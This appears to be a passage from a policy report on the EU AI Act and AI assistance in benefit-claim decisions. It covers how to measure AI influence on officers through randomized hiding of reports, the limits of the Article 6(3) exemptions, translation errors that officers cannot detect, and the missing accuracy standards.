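Three of the four rules depend on what officers do, which an office can partly measure. Records of how often outcomes match the AI's output help, but they don't show why the two match. If officers refuse 95% of the claims in which the AI reports a serious contradiction, they may be following the AI, or the contradictions may be so plain that they would have refused most of those claims anyway.

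The office can find out by having the AI check every claim but hiding its report from officers in a random half of cases. Suppose officers refuse 95% of contradicted claims when they see the report. If they refuse 93% without it, the AI changes few outcomes. If they refuse only 60% without it, the report raises the refusal rate by 35 percentage points, and it would be difficult to deny that the AI materially influences decisions.

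None of these laws requires this experiment. A small effect would not exempt the system under Article 6(3), because the four conditions are exhaustive and the European Commission does not allow a separate argument that a system is harmless. Planted errors can provide useful evidence for the British test, because an officer who catches most of them is evidently doing more than signing.

### An exempt system can still be inaccurate

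Classifying a system as high-risk determines which duties apply to it, but the classification is not evidence of whether the system does its sub-task well or whether officers make better decisions when they use it.

An exempt translation tool may need more testing than a high-risk tool whose errors are easy to see. The European Commission treats translating a benefit application as exempt because the step is unavoidable but not decisive for eligibility. Suppose the warehouse worker's husband writes in Polish that he dresses her *when* her hands are bad, and the AI translates this as *because* her hands are bad. The translation suggests that he helps her every day rather than on some days. An officer who doesn't read Polish can't notice this error, whereas she could check an extracted date by opening page 41. The Commission acknowledges that inaccurate court transcripts may affect fundamental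 rights, but says that this alone doesn't make transcription high-risk.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. Providers are presumed to comply if they follow official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published just one of these standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments until January 2027 on a template for this assessment.

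A completed assessment would show that an office had thought about who could be harmed, but the office would still have to test its officers to learn whether they catch the AI's mistakes. If the system is exempt, these high-risk duties don't apply, so an office that wants the supplier's error rates, or notice before the model changes, should require them in the contract.
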